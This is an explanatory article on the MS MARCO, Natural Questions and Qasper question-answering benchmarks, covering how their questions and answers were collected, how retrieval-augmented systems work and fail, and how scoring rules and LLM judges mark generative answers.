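# Qasper, Natural Questions and MS MARCO: what three question-answering benchmarks measure, and their limits as tests of generative systems

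## What a question-answering benchmark contains, and what a retrieval-augmented system does

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with human answers, used to compare systems. MS MARCO, Natural Questions and Qasper are three of the best known. Microsoft first released MS MARCO in 2016. Its questions, a little over a million, are anonymised queries to the Bing search engine or to Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. Google released Natural Questions in 2019. Its questions are Google search queries of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short time. The Allen Institute for AI published Qasper in 2021. People who work in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language) wrote its 5,049 questions, asking what they wanted to know about a research paper after reading only its title and abstract.

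Researchers built these datasets to test programs that answer from a text supplied with the question and search engines that rank passages. Researchers now also use them to judge language models that answer using a search component, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the standard resources for doing so. How well the scores measure these newer systems depends on what the benchmarks contain and how the systems work.

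### The parts of a benchmark

A question-answering benchmark has four parts: questions, source texts, human answers, and a scoring rule that compares a system's output with the human answers. Changing any of these parts produces a different test, even if the name stays the same.

*QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey by Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), describes a trade-off in choosing the form of the human answers. If the answer must be a stretch of words copied from the text, marking is easy because the number of possible answers is limited, but the benchmark cannot include questions whose answers the text only implies. Free-form answers allow such questions, but the reference answer (the human answer used for comparison) is probably not the only right one.

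Annotators usually also mark the gold passage (the passage that contains the answer) and whether the text they saw answers the question. "Unanswerable" in these datasets always means unanswerable from that text, and the answer may well exist elsewhere.

### Three tasks that go by the same name

"Question answering" covers at least three tasks. In reading comprehension, the system gets a question and a short text, and has to find the answer in the text or compose one from it. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic example, a Stanford dataset that pairs each question with one Wikipedia paragraph. In open-domain question answering, the system gets only the question. Whoever builds the system decides whether the evidence comes from a search through a large document collection or from the model's own memory (the "closed-book" setting).

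Questions are much harder to answer when a system has to find the relevant text itself. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues noted in *Natural Questions* that by 2019 systems outperformed humans on SQuAD, which supplies a paragraph with each question. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, removed the paragraphs and had their systems search more than 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text instead. The best system gave a matching answer to 33.2% of the SQuAD test questions. Some of the drop comes from questions that make little sense without their paragraph, such as one about which other auto club "chose to simplify the divide", but most of the added difficulty comes from the search.

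The third task falls between the other two. The system gets one long document, known to be the right one, and has to find the relevant part. In Qasper the document is a research paper, and in Natural Questions, as Google published it, the document is a Wikipedia page. Rogers and colleagues treat the amount of evidence as a continuum, with the task becoming more like search as the document gets longer.

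The same dataset can be used for different tasks. MS MARCO is a reading test when each question comes with about ten passages, and a search test when a system must search 8.8 million passages. Lee and colleagues turned Natural Questions into an open-domain test by discarding the Wikipedia page and keeping only the questions with very short answers. Two papers can therefore both report "accuracy on Natural Questions" but refer to different tasks.

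### Questions from people who did not know the answer

The questions in all three datasets are information-seeking. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) defines these as questions from someone who wants to know the answer and does not know it yet. For SQuAD, by contrast, crowdworkers saw a paragraph, spent about four minutes writing up to five questions on it, and highlighted the answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues told them to use their own words and disabled copy and paste, but the questions still shared an unnaturally large number of words with their paragraphs.

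Whether the question writers already knew the answer affects which systems do well. Lee and colleagues tested two search methods on five datasets. One was BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question, and the other was a neural network trained to match questions to texts. On the three datasets whose writers did not know the answer, the neural network scored 6 to 19 points higher, including 33.3% against 26.5% on Natural Questions. On the two whose writers did know, BM25 scored higher, with 47.1% against 45.0% on the trivia collection TriviaQA and 33.2% against 20.2% on SQuAD. The SQuAD gap has a second cause, which is that all its questions come from just 536 articles, making it poor material for training a search component. TriviaQA does not have that problem, and BM25 still scored higher there, though only by about two points.

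The three datasets all use real questions, but for somewhat different reasons. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *MS MARCO*, argued that questions from search logs, typing errors included, come closer to what people actually want to know. Kwiatkowski and colleagues were more concerned with difficulty. They argued that a question designed to be unanswerable is easy to spot, whereas deciding whether a paragraph fully answers a real question takes some understanding. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) introduced Qasper in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*. They agreed that questions should be real but thought that search queries lean towards generic facts, because the person typing has no particular document in mind. They therefore had people write questions about a paper after reading its title and abstract. In a sample of 200 Qasper questions,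 two thirds applied only to the paper they were written about.

Real questions have drawbacks, though. They are often vague, and Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous. They also tend to be simple, because people rarely ask a search engine complicated questions that they don't expect it to handle. Lee and colleagues point out that annotators need a tool to find the answers, which biases the data towards whatever the tool retrieves. For both search-query datasets, the tool was the company's own search engine.

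Even so, this is probably the feature that transfers best to retrieval-augmented systems, whose users are normally also asking because they do not know.

### A retrieval-augmented system, step by step

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system has two parts. The retriever searches a document collection, called the corpus, and fetches passages from it. The generator, a language model, then answers with those passages in its prompt. People usually build such a system to get answers about material the model never saw in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

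The builder first splits the documents into chunks, because most are too long to search or feed to a model whole. In the simplest case, each chunk is a fixed number of words, with some overlap between chunks. A bad split causes errors that later steps cannot easily fix. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline like those in commercial use and sorted its mistakes into sixteen types. In one case, the document was split just after a sentence saying that a travel company had launched an online booking platform. The next chunk mentioned only "this user-friendly platform", and the system replied that the documents did not specify which platform it was.

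Next the builder stores the chunks in a searchable index. A word index supports formulas like BM25. A dense index stores each chunk as an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. Word matching fails on paraphrases and embeddings are weaker on rare names and codes, so many systems use both. Either can fail on a chunk that does not name its subject. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, Leung and colleagues' system gave only a vague answer about location, climate and topography. It missed the specific reason, that the country faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of typhoons form, because the chunk containing that fact referred to the Philippines only as "the country".

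The retriever then scores the chunks against a question and returns the top k, where k is a number the builder chose. If the chunk with the answer is not among them, this is a missed passage. It happens easily with two-part questions. When Leung and colleagues asked about the financing of two companies, all the top-ranked chunks concerned only one of them.

Before the system assembles the prompt from the question, the instructions and the retrieved chunks, a second model, called a reranker, often reorders the chunks and drops the weakest. A needed passage can be lost at this step too. In one case, a question compared two prison sentences and the retriever found both, but one fell below the reranker's cutoff and never reached the generator. Passing every chunk to the generator doesn't solve the problem, because models make worse use of long prompts and irrelevant passages can mislead them.

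Finally the generator writes the answer, and here things can go wrong in several ways even if the search was perfect:

- An ignored passage. The answer is in the prompt and the model fails to pick it out, which *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) calls "not extracted".
- An unsupported claim. Leung and colleagues' system gave a patient a history of Parkinson's disease that appeared nowhere in the retrieved records. Whether the passages support the answer is the question of grounding, and it is separate from whether the answer is correct.
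- A failure to refuse. The corpus did not record how much a certain company raised in December 2018, and the system answered that it had raised nothing.

In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The steps are the same but may repeat many times. According to Tang and colleagues, researchers still test these systems mostly on older benchmarks, including Natural Questions.

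A score on the final answer does not distinguish between these failures. Tang and colleagues particularly stress the difference between evidence the system never retrieved and evidence it retrieved but ignored, because the two need different remedies. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports an experiment on questions that take several steps, or "hops", to answer. Where the system had missed the right passage, searching again with a reranker raised accuracy by 25.3%. Where it had the marked passage but the passage lacked the needed fact, searching again changed accuracy by only −0.5%. These latter cases made up 27.3% of all hops, and a better retriever would not have helped with them.

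### How the scores work

Suppose the question is when a ferry service opened. The reference answer is "May 1995" and the system answers "The service opened in May 1995". A person would mark that as right.

Exact match, which Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced for SQuAD along with token F1, is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. The answer "service opened in May 1995" scores 0 against the reference "May 1995" because it contains extra words.

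Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. After the article goes, the system's answer has five words, of which two are in the reference, so precision is 2/5. Both words of the reference are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57

If a question has several reference answers, the system's answer is scored against the one it matches best, and the system's overall score is the average over questions. Even humans do not reach 100 on these measures. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others' and got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches came from differences like "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

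ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Here that is the two-word sequence "May 1995". With articles kept, the answer has six words, so precision is 2/6, recall is again 1, and the harmonic mean is 0.5. Unlike token F1, ROUGE-L depends on word order, so "1995 May" would get a token F1 of 1 but a ROUGE-L of 0.5. Neither rule measures meaning, so the wrong answer "May 1996" gets 0.5 on both. None of the three rules measures grounding, because they compare the answer only with the reference and not with the retrieved passages.

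Search has its own measures. Recall@k is the share of questions whose gold passage is among the first k results. MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) is the average over questions of 1 divided by the rank of the first gold passage, or 0 if there is none in the top ten. If two questions have their gold passages at ranks 1 and 4, Recall@3 is 0.5, Recall@5 is 1, and MRR@10 is (1 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.625. Adding a third question with its gold passage at rank 12 lowers MRR@10 to 0.42 and Recall@10 to 0.67.

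MRR@10 is the official measure for ranking passages on MS MARCO, which has roughly one marked passage per question (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, *MS MARCO*, 2021). *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?* (2021) explains the assumption behind reciprocal rank, that a user wants one relevant document and its value to them falls quickly further down the list. This fits a generator less well than a person scanning search results. A system that puts five passages in the prompt includes the right one whether it ranks first or fourth, and Recall@5 is the same in both cases.

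Recall also sets a rough upper limit on answer scores. *Composable NLP Workflows for BERT-based Ranking and QA System* (2025) describes a ranker that feeds an answering model on MS MARCO. The ranker's Recall@10 was 58%, from which the paper infers that answer scores must be at least 40% lower than in a test that supplies the right passage. The drop could be smaller, because an unmarked passage may also contain the answer, and MS MARCO's editors did not have to mark every useful passage.

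"F1" has more than one meaning in the three datasets' original scores. Qasper's answer score is token F1, as above, while its evidence score is an F1 calculated over paragraphs, tables and figures. In Natural Questions, F1 combines precision and recall over whole answers, with no partial credit for overlapping words. MS MARCO's answer scores also include BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts have in common.

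| Dataset | Question source | Text supplied | Answer form | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (2016) | Bing and Cortana queries | About ten web passages | Written by a human editor, or "no answer" | ROUGE-L and BLEU; MRR@10 for ranking passages |
| Natural Questions (2019) | Google queries | One Wikipedia page | A paragraph or table, plus a short answer where there is one, or neither | Precision, recall and F1 over whole answers |
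| Qasper (2021) | Readers of a paper's title and abstract | One research paper | Copied text, free text, yes/no or "unanswerable", with evidence | Token F1 for answers; F1 over pieces of evidence |

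## Natural Questions as published: find the answer on one Wikipedia page

In Natural Questions as Google published it, a system gets a question and one whole Wikipedia page. It has to mark the paragraph, table or list that answers the question and, where possible, the few words that give the answer. If the page does not answer the question, the correct output is a blank. The pages average 131 paragraphs, according to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*.

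### From search log to question

Kwiatkowski and colleagues set the eight-word minimum for Google queries because longer queries are more complex and make a harder test. Many long queries are not questions, so they kept only those that fitted one of five patterns. Two of the patterns match queries that start with a word like "who", "when" or "where" followed by a verb, such as "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s". The others match names and category words, and so accept both "how far is chardon ohio from cleveland ohio" and "american comedian on have i got news for you", which works as a question though it isn't phrased as one. A manual check showed that the patterns accepted most real questions, except those beginning "how to".

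Finally, they ran each question through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page appeared in the first five results. They paired each remaining question with the highest-ranked Wikipedia page.

Natural Questions therefore contains no short queries, requests for instructions, questions on subjects where Wikipedia ranks poorly, or questions that only one person would ask. About 69% of the questions in the development set, which researchers use to check a system before the final test, have a question word like "who" or "when". The dataset has no equivalent of an employee's question to a company's assistant about how to claim travel expenses.

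### Three decisions by one annotator

About 50 annotators worked through the pairs of question and page, taking 80 seconds over each on average. A single annotator made three decisions in a row:

1. Is this a good question? The annotator saw only the question at this point, not the page. A bad question was ambiguous, incomprehensible, a request for an opinion, dependent on a clearly false assumption, or not clearly a request for facts. Annotators rejected 14% of questions here.
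2. Does the page have a long answer? This is the earliest paragraph, table, list or list item that contains everything a reader needs to work out the answer. The annotator left a blank if the page lacked the answer, and also if the answer was there but spread over several paragraphs. Another 37% of questions ended at this step.
3. Is there a short answer inside the long one? This can be one or more names or phrases (35% of all questions), or "yes" or "no" (1%). The remaining 13% have a long answer only.

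49% of the questions have a long answer and 36% have a short or yes/no answer. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph about the actor's looks and the short answer is "jet-black". For "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", the annotator marked a paragraph explaining that the R stands for Regina, but no short answer. Nearly three quarters of the long answers are paragraphs, and most of the rest are tables.

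Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the 51% of questions without an answer, because they regard deciding whether to answer as a core part of the task. The published dataset therefore includes opinion questions, ambiguous questions and questions with false premises, for which the correct output is blank. They are removed only in the later version that omits the Wikipedia page, which keeps just the questions with short answers.

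### What a blank can mean

A blank covers several different situations. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* reports a study of 450 development questions for which all the annotators had left a blank. The researchers searched the web for the answers themselves and sorted the questions by cause:

| Why the question has no answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ill-defined | 38% | "the judds love can build a bridge album" |
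| The answer is a simple fact that is not on this page | 25% | "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd" |
| No single paragraph answers it fully | 20% | "what is the difference between a bernese mountain dog and a swiss mountain dog" |
| The annotators missed the answer | 8% | "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day" |
| It needs several facts combined | 6% | "how many states in india have at least one international border" |
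| It rests on a false premise | 3% | "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" |

When the answer was a simple fact, the researchers found about three quarters of the answers on websites outside Wikipedia and another 22% on a different Wikipedia page. A system with a larger corpus could answer these questions correctly and still be marked wrong under the original answer key.

Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, found a much higher rate of bad premises. Two of them read 100 unanswerable "who", "what" and "when" questions and found that an unsupported assumption explained 30%, or about 21% of all unanswerable questions if other types have none. For example, "what is the stock symbol for mars candy" has no answer because Mars is not a publicly traded company. Most of the gap between 3% and 30% probably comes from the definitions. Kim and colleagues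 counted any assumption that the page did not support, whereas the 3% covers only false assumptions. Under their definition, a question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel has a bad premise if the page doesn't mention shops. Their two readers also agreed only moderately with each other.

Kim and colleagues showed five raters different replies to 100 questions that rest on an unsupported assumption. The raters preferred a reply that pointed out the assumption to a bare "This question is unanswerable". The official scoring gives both replies the same credit, because it checks only whether the answer was left blank.

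Systems can also identify some unanswerable questions without reading the page. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* tested a model that saw only the question, and it correctly predicted whether the question had an answer 72.7% of the time, against 58.9% for guessing "answerable" every time. A question-answering model that also saw the page scored 82.5%. The researchers looked at 50 questions that both models had classified correctly, and about a third were obviously too vague or were not questions at all.

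The same experiment included SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD with deliberately unanswerable questions, and the results partly support Kwiatkowski and colleagues' view that such questions are easy to spot. A model given the text judged correctly whether a SQuAD 2.0 question was answerable 94.1% of the time, so the decision is easier there than in Natural Questions. However, a model given only the question beat guessing by roughly 13 points on both datasets.

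### Scoring against five annotators

Each of the 307,373 training questions has one annotation. The 7,830 development questions and 7,842 test questions each have annotations from five different people, and Google keeps the test annotations hidden.

To be scored correct, a system must give an answer if at least two of the five annotators gave one, and it may match any of theirs. If fewer than two did, the system must leave a blank. Suppose annotator A marks the third paragraph of a page, B marks the seventh, and C, D and E leave a blank. Only paragraphs three and seven are correct, and a blank is wrong even though most of the annotators left one. If B had also left a blank, only A would have answered, so a blank would be correct and paragraph three would be wrong.

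The threshold of two comes from a study in which 25 people annotated the same questions. When at least 40% of them gave an answer, experts accepted more than 93% of the answers they checked. Below 40%, more than a third of the answers were wrong.

Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions needing an answer that the system answers correctly. If six of ten questions need an answer, a system that answers five and gets three right has a precision of 3/5, a recall of 3/6 and an F1 of 0.55. Correctly leaving a question blank adds nothing to either score, but answering it wrongly would lower precision. A system that leaves every question blank has a recall of zero.

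The official scoring script slightly inflates the systems' results. Each system gives a confidence score with each answer, and the script finds the cutoff that gives the highest F1 and treats every answer below it as a blank (Wang, Shou and colleagues, 2020, *No Answer is Better Than Wrong Answer*). The script uses the correct answers to find this cutoff, whereas anyone running a real system has to choose one in advance.

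### How reliable the human answers are

Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked the annotations for a sample of 139 questions that an annotator had answered. Four experts, who had also written the annotation guidelines, judged each answer independently and then met to agree on a verdict. They accepted 90% of the long answers and 84% of the short ones.

Those figures include many answers that the experts called "correct (but debatable)", meaning that a reasonable person could be satisfied with the answer and another reasonable person could object:

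| Experts' verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beyond reasonable doubt | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

One debatable case is the question "who was the first person to see earth from space". The annotator marked a paragraph about Yuri Gagarin's flight, which describes him as the first human in outer space but doesn't state that the spacecraft had a window. Counting this as correct seems fair, since most people who asked the question would be happy with the answer. But only a little over half of the answers are beyond dispute. The sample is also only 139 questions, so the 90% could easily be off by five points either way.

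The experts looked only at answers that annotators had given, so the study could not show how often annotators missed one. In later work, 8% of the 450 blanks above turned out to have an answer on the page, as did 8% of Kim and colleagues' 100. The rate is low, but a system that finds such an answer loses points for it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* reports that this happened with the model it tested.

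To see how much people differ, Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 24 more annotations for each of the 139 questions. When more than 80% of the 25 annotators gave an answer, the experts nearly always agreed with it. When fewer than 20% did, the answer was usually wrong. The debatable answers mostly fell in between. The annotators largely agreed on where the long answer was: the most popular choice accounted for 83% of long answers, and the two most popular for 96%. Some pages give the answer in many places, though. For a question about what light bulb filaments are made of, annotators marked seven passages that mention tungsten.

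Short answers varied more. The most extreme case was the question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", to which the 25 annotators gave 11 distinct answers, all correct. Six marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Six others chose longer phrases that name the valve and the pulmonary arteries. The remaining five thought no short answer was good enough.

The official scoring has no partial credit, so these small differences count. If Google had drawn five of those 25 people at random to make the answer key, there would be a 38% chance that none of them had marked exactly "lungs", and a system that answered "lungs" would then be marked wrong. Answers to most questions vary far less, but the most popular short answer still accounts for only 64% of all short answers. This is one reason both people and systems score lower on short answers than on long ones.

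### Human and machine scores

Annotators disagree too much for a perfect score to be achievable, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimated how well people do. A single annotator, scored against five others, got an F1 of 73.4 on long answers and 57.5 on short ones. The researchers also combined 20 people's annotations into one, using the most common answer if at least eight of the 20 had given an answer and leaving a blank otherwise. The combined annotations scored 87.2 on long answers and 75.7 on short ones, which the researchers treat as the practical upper limit.

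A system can outscore the single annotator without understanding the page better than a person does. If each annotator has a 31% chance of giving a particular answer and otherwise leaves a blank, the chance that at least two of five give it, as the two-out-of-five rule requires, is about even. A system that has learned these odds should answer whenever each annotator's chance of giving the answer is above 31%, but one person with a 31% chance would leave a blank more than two thirds of the time. This is also why the single annotator's precision (80.4%) is much higher than the recall (67.6%). Outscoring one annotator is therefore a weaker achievement than it sounds, and the combined annotator is the better comparison.

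The first systems scored far below both. The simplest baseline always chose the first paragraph of the page and scored 27.8 on long answers in the development set. Another scored 32.4 by copying the answer from the most similar training question about the same page, which was possible because 79% of the development pages also appear in the training data. The best of the 2019 baselines used one model to choose the long answer and a second to find the short answer inside it. It scored 54.8 on long answers, but only 32.0 on lists.

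Later systems improved quickly. The table shows F1 on the hidden test set, except for the two human rows, which come from the much smaller set of questions with 25 annotations. Comparisons between people and systems are therefore approximate.

| System | Date | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2019 pipeline | January 2019 | 55.0 | 31.5 |
| BERT baseline | January 2019 | 66.2 | 52.1 |
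| RikiNet, single model | November 2019 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| ReflectionNet, three models combined | May 2020 | 77.2 | 64.1 |
| Poolingformer, three models combined | 2021 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| *Single annotator* | | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| *Combined annotators* | | 87.2 | 75.7 |

The first large gain in scores came from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on large amounts of text. *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (2019) reports that BERT closed 30% of the gap between the first baselines and the upper limit on long answers, and 50% on short ones. Within a year, *RikiNet* (2020) described the first single model to score above the single annotator.

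The next gains came partly from better decisions about when to give no answer. Wang and colleagues' ReflectionNet uses two models. The first proposes an answer to every question. The second takes the question, the proposed answer and some of the first model's internal scores, and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Adding the second model, with the first unchanged, raised the long-answer score on the development set from 73.0 to 75.9.

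Most earlier models read a page in pieces of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), because the computation required by the standard method grows with the square of the length. *Poolingformer* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) reads 4,096 tokens at a time. It compares each token with its near neighbours in full and with a wider stretch in compressed form, so the computation grows in proportion to the length. The combined version scored 79.8 on long answers, which was the top of the official leaderboard at the time and about seven points below the combined annotators. Its short-answer score was below ReflectionNet's 64.1.

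Progress on the original task seems to have stopped there. *A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research* (2023) still lists Poolingformer's 79.8 as the best long-answer score. Google's pages suggest that the contest is formally open. They still give instructions for submitting a system, with one official attempt allowed a week, and the *User FAQ* mentions possibly refreshing the test set but not closing the contest. It may no longer be maintained, though. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes discussions on the code-hosting site GitHub, lists a complaint, open for more than two years, from a user of the dataset who could not reach the official email address. By 2020 interest was already moving to the version in which systems aren't given the page. The EfficientQA contest, held that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and described in *Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering*,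 was based on that version.

### What the original task tests in a retrieval-augmented system

The original task tests whether a system can find the relevant part of a long document and recognise when the document does not contain the answer. A generator needs both abilities. By 2020 systems were good at finding the right part. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* reports that ETC, a model designed for long documents, scored 75.8 on long answers in the development set. When the researchers told it which questions had an answer, its score rose to 84.6, only 2.6 points below the combined annotators. Most of the gap between ETC and the annotators on long answers therefore came from deciding when to give no answer.

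Recall at a fixed precision is more useful than F1 to a company that would rather give no answer than a wrong one, and it shows a larger gap between ReflectionNet and the combined annotators. Wang and colleagues measured recall at 90% precision, which means raising the confidence cutoff until nine out of ten answers are right. At that level, ReflectionNet found about half of the long answers it should have found, while the combined annotators found 84.6%. On short answers, the best version of ReflectionNet found 29%.

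Even a good score at recognising blanks carries over only partly to a RAG system. Such a system should ask users what they mean when a question is ambiguous, and tell them when its documents lack the answer. The correct output in Natural Questions is a blank in both cases, so the score does not show whether a system can tell them apart. Blanks for answers spread over several paragraphs are an even worse guide, because combining passages is one of the things people build RAG systems to do. A system that wrote a good comparison of the two mountain dogs would be doing its job, but the expected output is a blank.

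The task also leaves out the search. Google's search engine found the page, and the researchers dropped every question for which no suitable Wikipedia page appeared near the top of the results. A system therefore never has to choose between competing documents, and only in a minority of cases does it have to notice that the page is about the wrong subject. For example, the question "when did the salvation army come to australia" was paired with a page about the Safe Schools Coalition Australia. Kim and colleagues attributed only 6% of their unanswerable questions to such mismatches.

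A system answers by selecting spans of the page, or "yes" or "no", so it doesn't have to write anything. The scoring script checks whether the spans match the ones the annotators marked. This makes grounding easy to check, since every long answer is a piece of the source. But a language model that replied "It goes to the lungs through the pulmonary arteries" would have to point to a span of the page before the script could score it.

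## Natural Questions without the page: marking short answers from generative models

Language models' scores on Natural Questions usually come from NQ-open, a version that leaves out the Wikipedia page. The system gets only the question and writes an answer instead of selecting a span of text. Lee and colleagues made this version in 2019 to compare BM25 with neural search.

### What changes when the page goes

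Besides dropping the page and the questions without a short answer, Lee and colleagues discarded answers of more than five tokens, because longer ones tend to read like excerpts. Google keeps the original test set hidden, so the researchers tested on the original development set and held back a tenth of the training questions for development. This left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. Each question has one or more reference answers, and a system has to match one of them exactly.

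Lee and colleagues searched a copy of English Wikipedia from 20 December 2018. Other researchers use a newer copy, or have a language model answer from memory without any documents.

The conversion to NQ-open removed more than half of the 7,830 questions in the original development set. It dropped questions that need an explanation, such as why Queen Elizabeth signs her name "Elizabeth R", and questions with no answer on the page. In the original task, answering one of these unanswerable questions lowers precision. In NQ-open every question has an answer, and "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore never lowers a system's score, so the score doesn't measure whether the system can tell when to refuse.

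The test questions are also more doubtful than the training questions. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, traced this to the number of annotators. A question gets into NQ-open if at least one annotator gave it a short answer, and training questions had one annotator while test questions had five. If each annotator has a 50% chance of finding a short answer, a question has a 50% chance of entering the training set but a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of entering the test set. For 33.9% of the test questions, most of the annotators had found no short answer. When only one of the five gave an answer, the correct response under the original scoring is to leave the question blank, but NQ-open requires that one annotator's answer.

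The extra annotators also make the marking more generous, because test questions have 1.8 different reference answers on average and development questions only 1.2. DPR, a widely used system that searches with embeddings and then copies a span from a passage, scored 39.8% on the development set and 41.5% on the test set. When Min and colleagues counted only the first reference answer, it scored 37.0% and 29.8%. Under the official rule, the test set's harder questions and more generous marking roughly cancel out.

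### What exact match rejects

Exact match suits systems that copy a few words from a page, but language models tend to write sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) marked answers by hand to measure how much this matters.

The researchers drew 301 questions at random from the Natural Questions test set and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Ten of the systems search Wikipedia and pass 20 to 100 passages to a model that answers from them. The other two are versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from before ChatGPT, answering from memory. One got only the question ("zero-shot"), and the other also got 64 sample questions with answers ("few-shot"). Two of the researchers marked every answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer. They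 could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers, and a third person settled those.

The researchers also tried two automatic alternatives to exact match. One was BEM, a small model trained to decide whether two answers to a question mean the same. The other was InstructGPT itself as an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether an answer is right). Its prompt contained the question, a reference answer and the system's answer, and asked if the answer was correct. The table shows the share of the 301 questions that each method counted as correct, for six of the systems:

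| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | Human markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 65.8% | 70.4% | 73.1% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 63.8% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 73.1% |

All 12 systems scored higher with human markers than by exact match, by 24 points on average. Zero-shot InstructGPT gained almost 59 points, while DPR gained only 13. The two InstructGPT versions ranked last by exact match, but the few-shot version ranked first by human marking. Its lead over the next two systems was only eight questions out of 301, so the order at the top is uncertain.

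Kamalloo and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Against the human ranking, exact match scored 0.23, token F1 0.37, BEM 0.70 and the InstructGPT judge 0.75. Ignoring ties, this means that exact match put about 62% of pairs of systems in the same order as the humans did, and the judge about 88%, compared with 50% by chance. Both percentages would probably be higher without the two InstructGPT versions, because the automatic methods largely agreed with the humans about the order of the ten search systems.

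The human markers accepted 493 answers that matched no reference answer, and Kamalloo and colleagues sorted these by cause:

| Why exact match rejected a correct answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| The question has a list of possible answers, and the reference has only some of them | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly |
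| More or less detail than the reference | 15.0% | "1960" or "July 4, 1960" for the date of the 50th star on the US flag |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference answer | 14% | "Mestizos" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the reference was "K'iche" |

The few left over were numbers in another form, like "the 16th century" for "1524".

Much of this comes from how answers are written, and a simple fix would recover some of it. CuratedTREC, an older collection, gives its reference answers as patterns that accept several ways of writing the same thing. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the marking on 444 of its questions with seven of the systems. Scores from pattern matching were on average 9.9 points below those from human marking, but both methods ranked the systems in the same order, apart from the two InstructGPT versions.

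### How well a language model marks the answers

An LLM judge avoids most of the errors of exact match. The InstructGPT judge accepted 344 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, but it also accepted invented details, which exact match rarely does.

Zero-shot InstructGPT tends to write long statements with additional information, some of it false. The human markers rejected 86 of its answers, and in 47 of those they found content that no source supported. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, an error on about 10% of all the questions. This is why the judge ranked the zero-shot version first at 77.1%, while the humans gave it 71.4%. The length of the answers seems a likelier cause than bias towards the judge's own model, because BEM, a different model, also ranked the zero-shot version above the few-shot one.

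Wang, Cheng and colleagues ran a similar but larger study in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023). They removed questions whose answers change over time or whose reference answers had serious faults, which left 3,020 of the 3,610 test questions. They kept some reference answers with factual errors and marked the models' responses against them, so their human scores measure agreement with the answer key more than factual accuracy.

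They tested DPR together with FiD, a model that writes an answer from many passages, and four language-model products. For the language models they used a looser rule than exact match and counted an answer as correct if a reference answer appeared anywhere in it:

| System | Automatic matching | Human markers |
|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 59.2% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57.9% | 73.0% |
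| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 61.8% | 78.8% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% |

The gains are again larger for the language models, at 14 to 17 points compared with about 10 for DPR + FiD. The order changes much less than in the other study, probably because the looser rule already allows long sentences. Only ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and DPR + FiD swap places.

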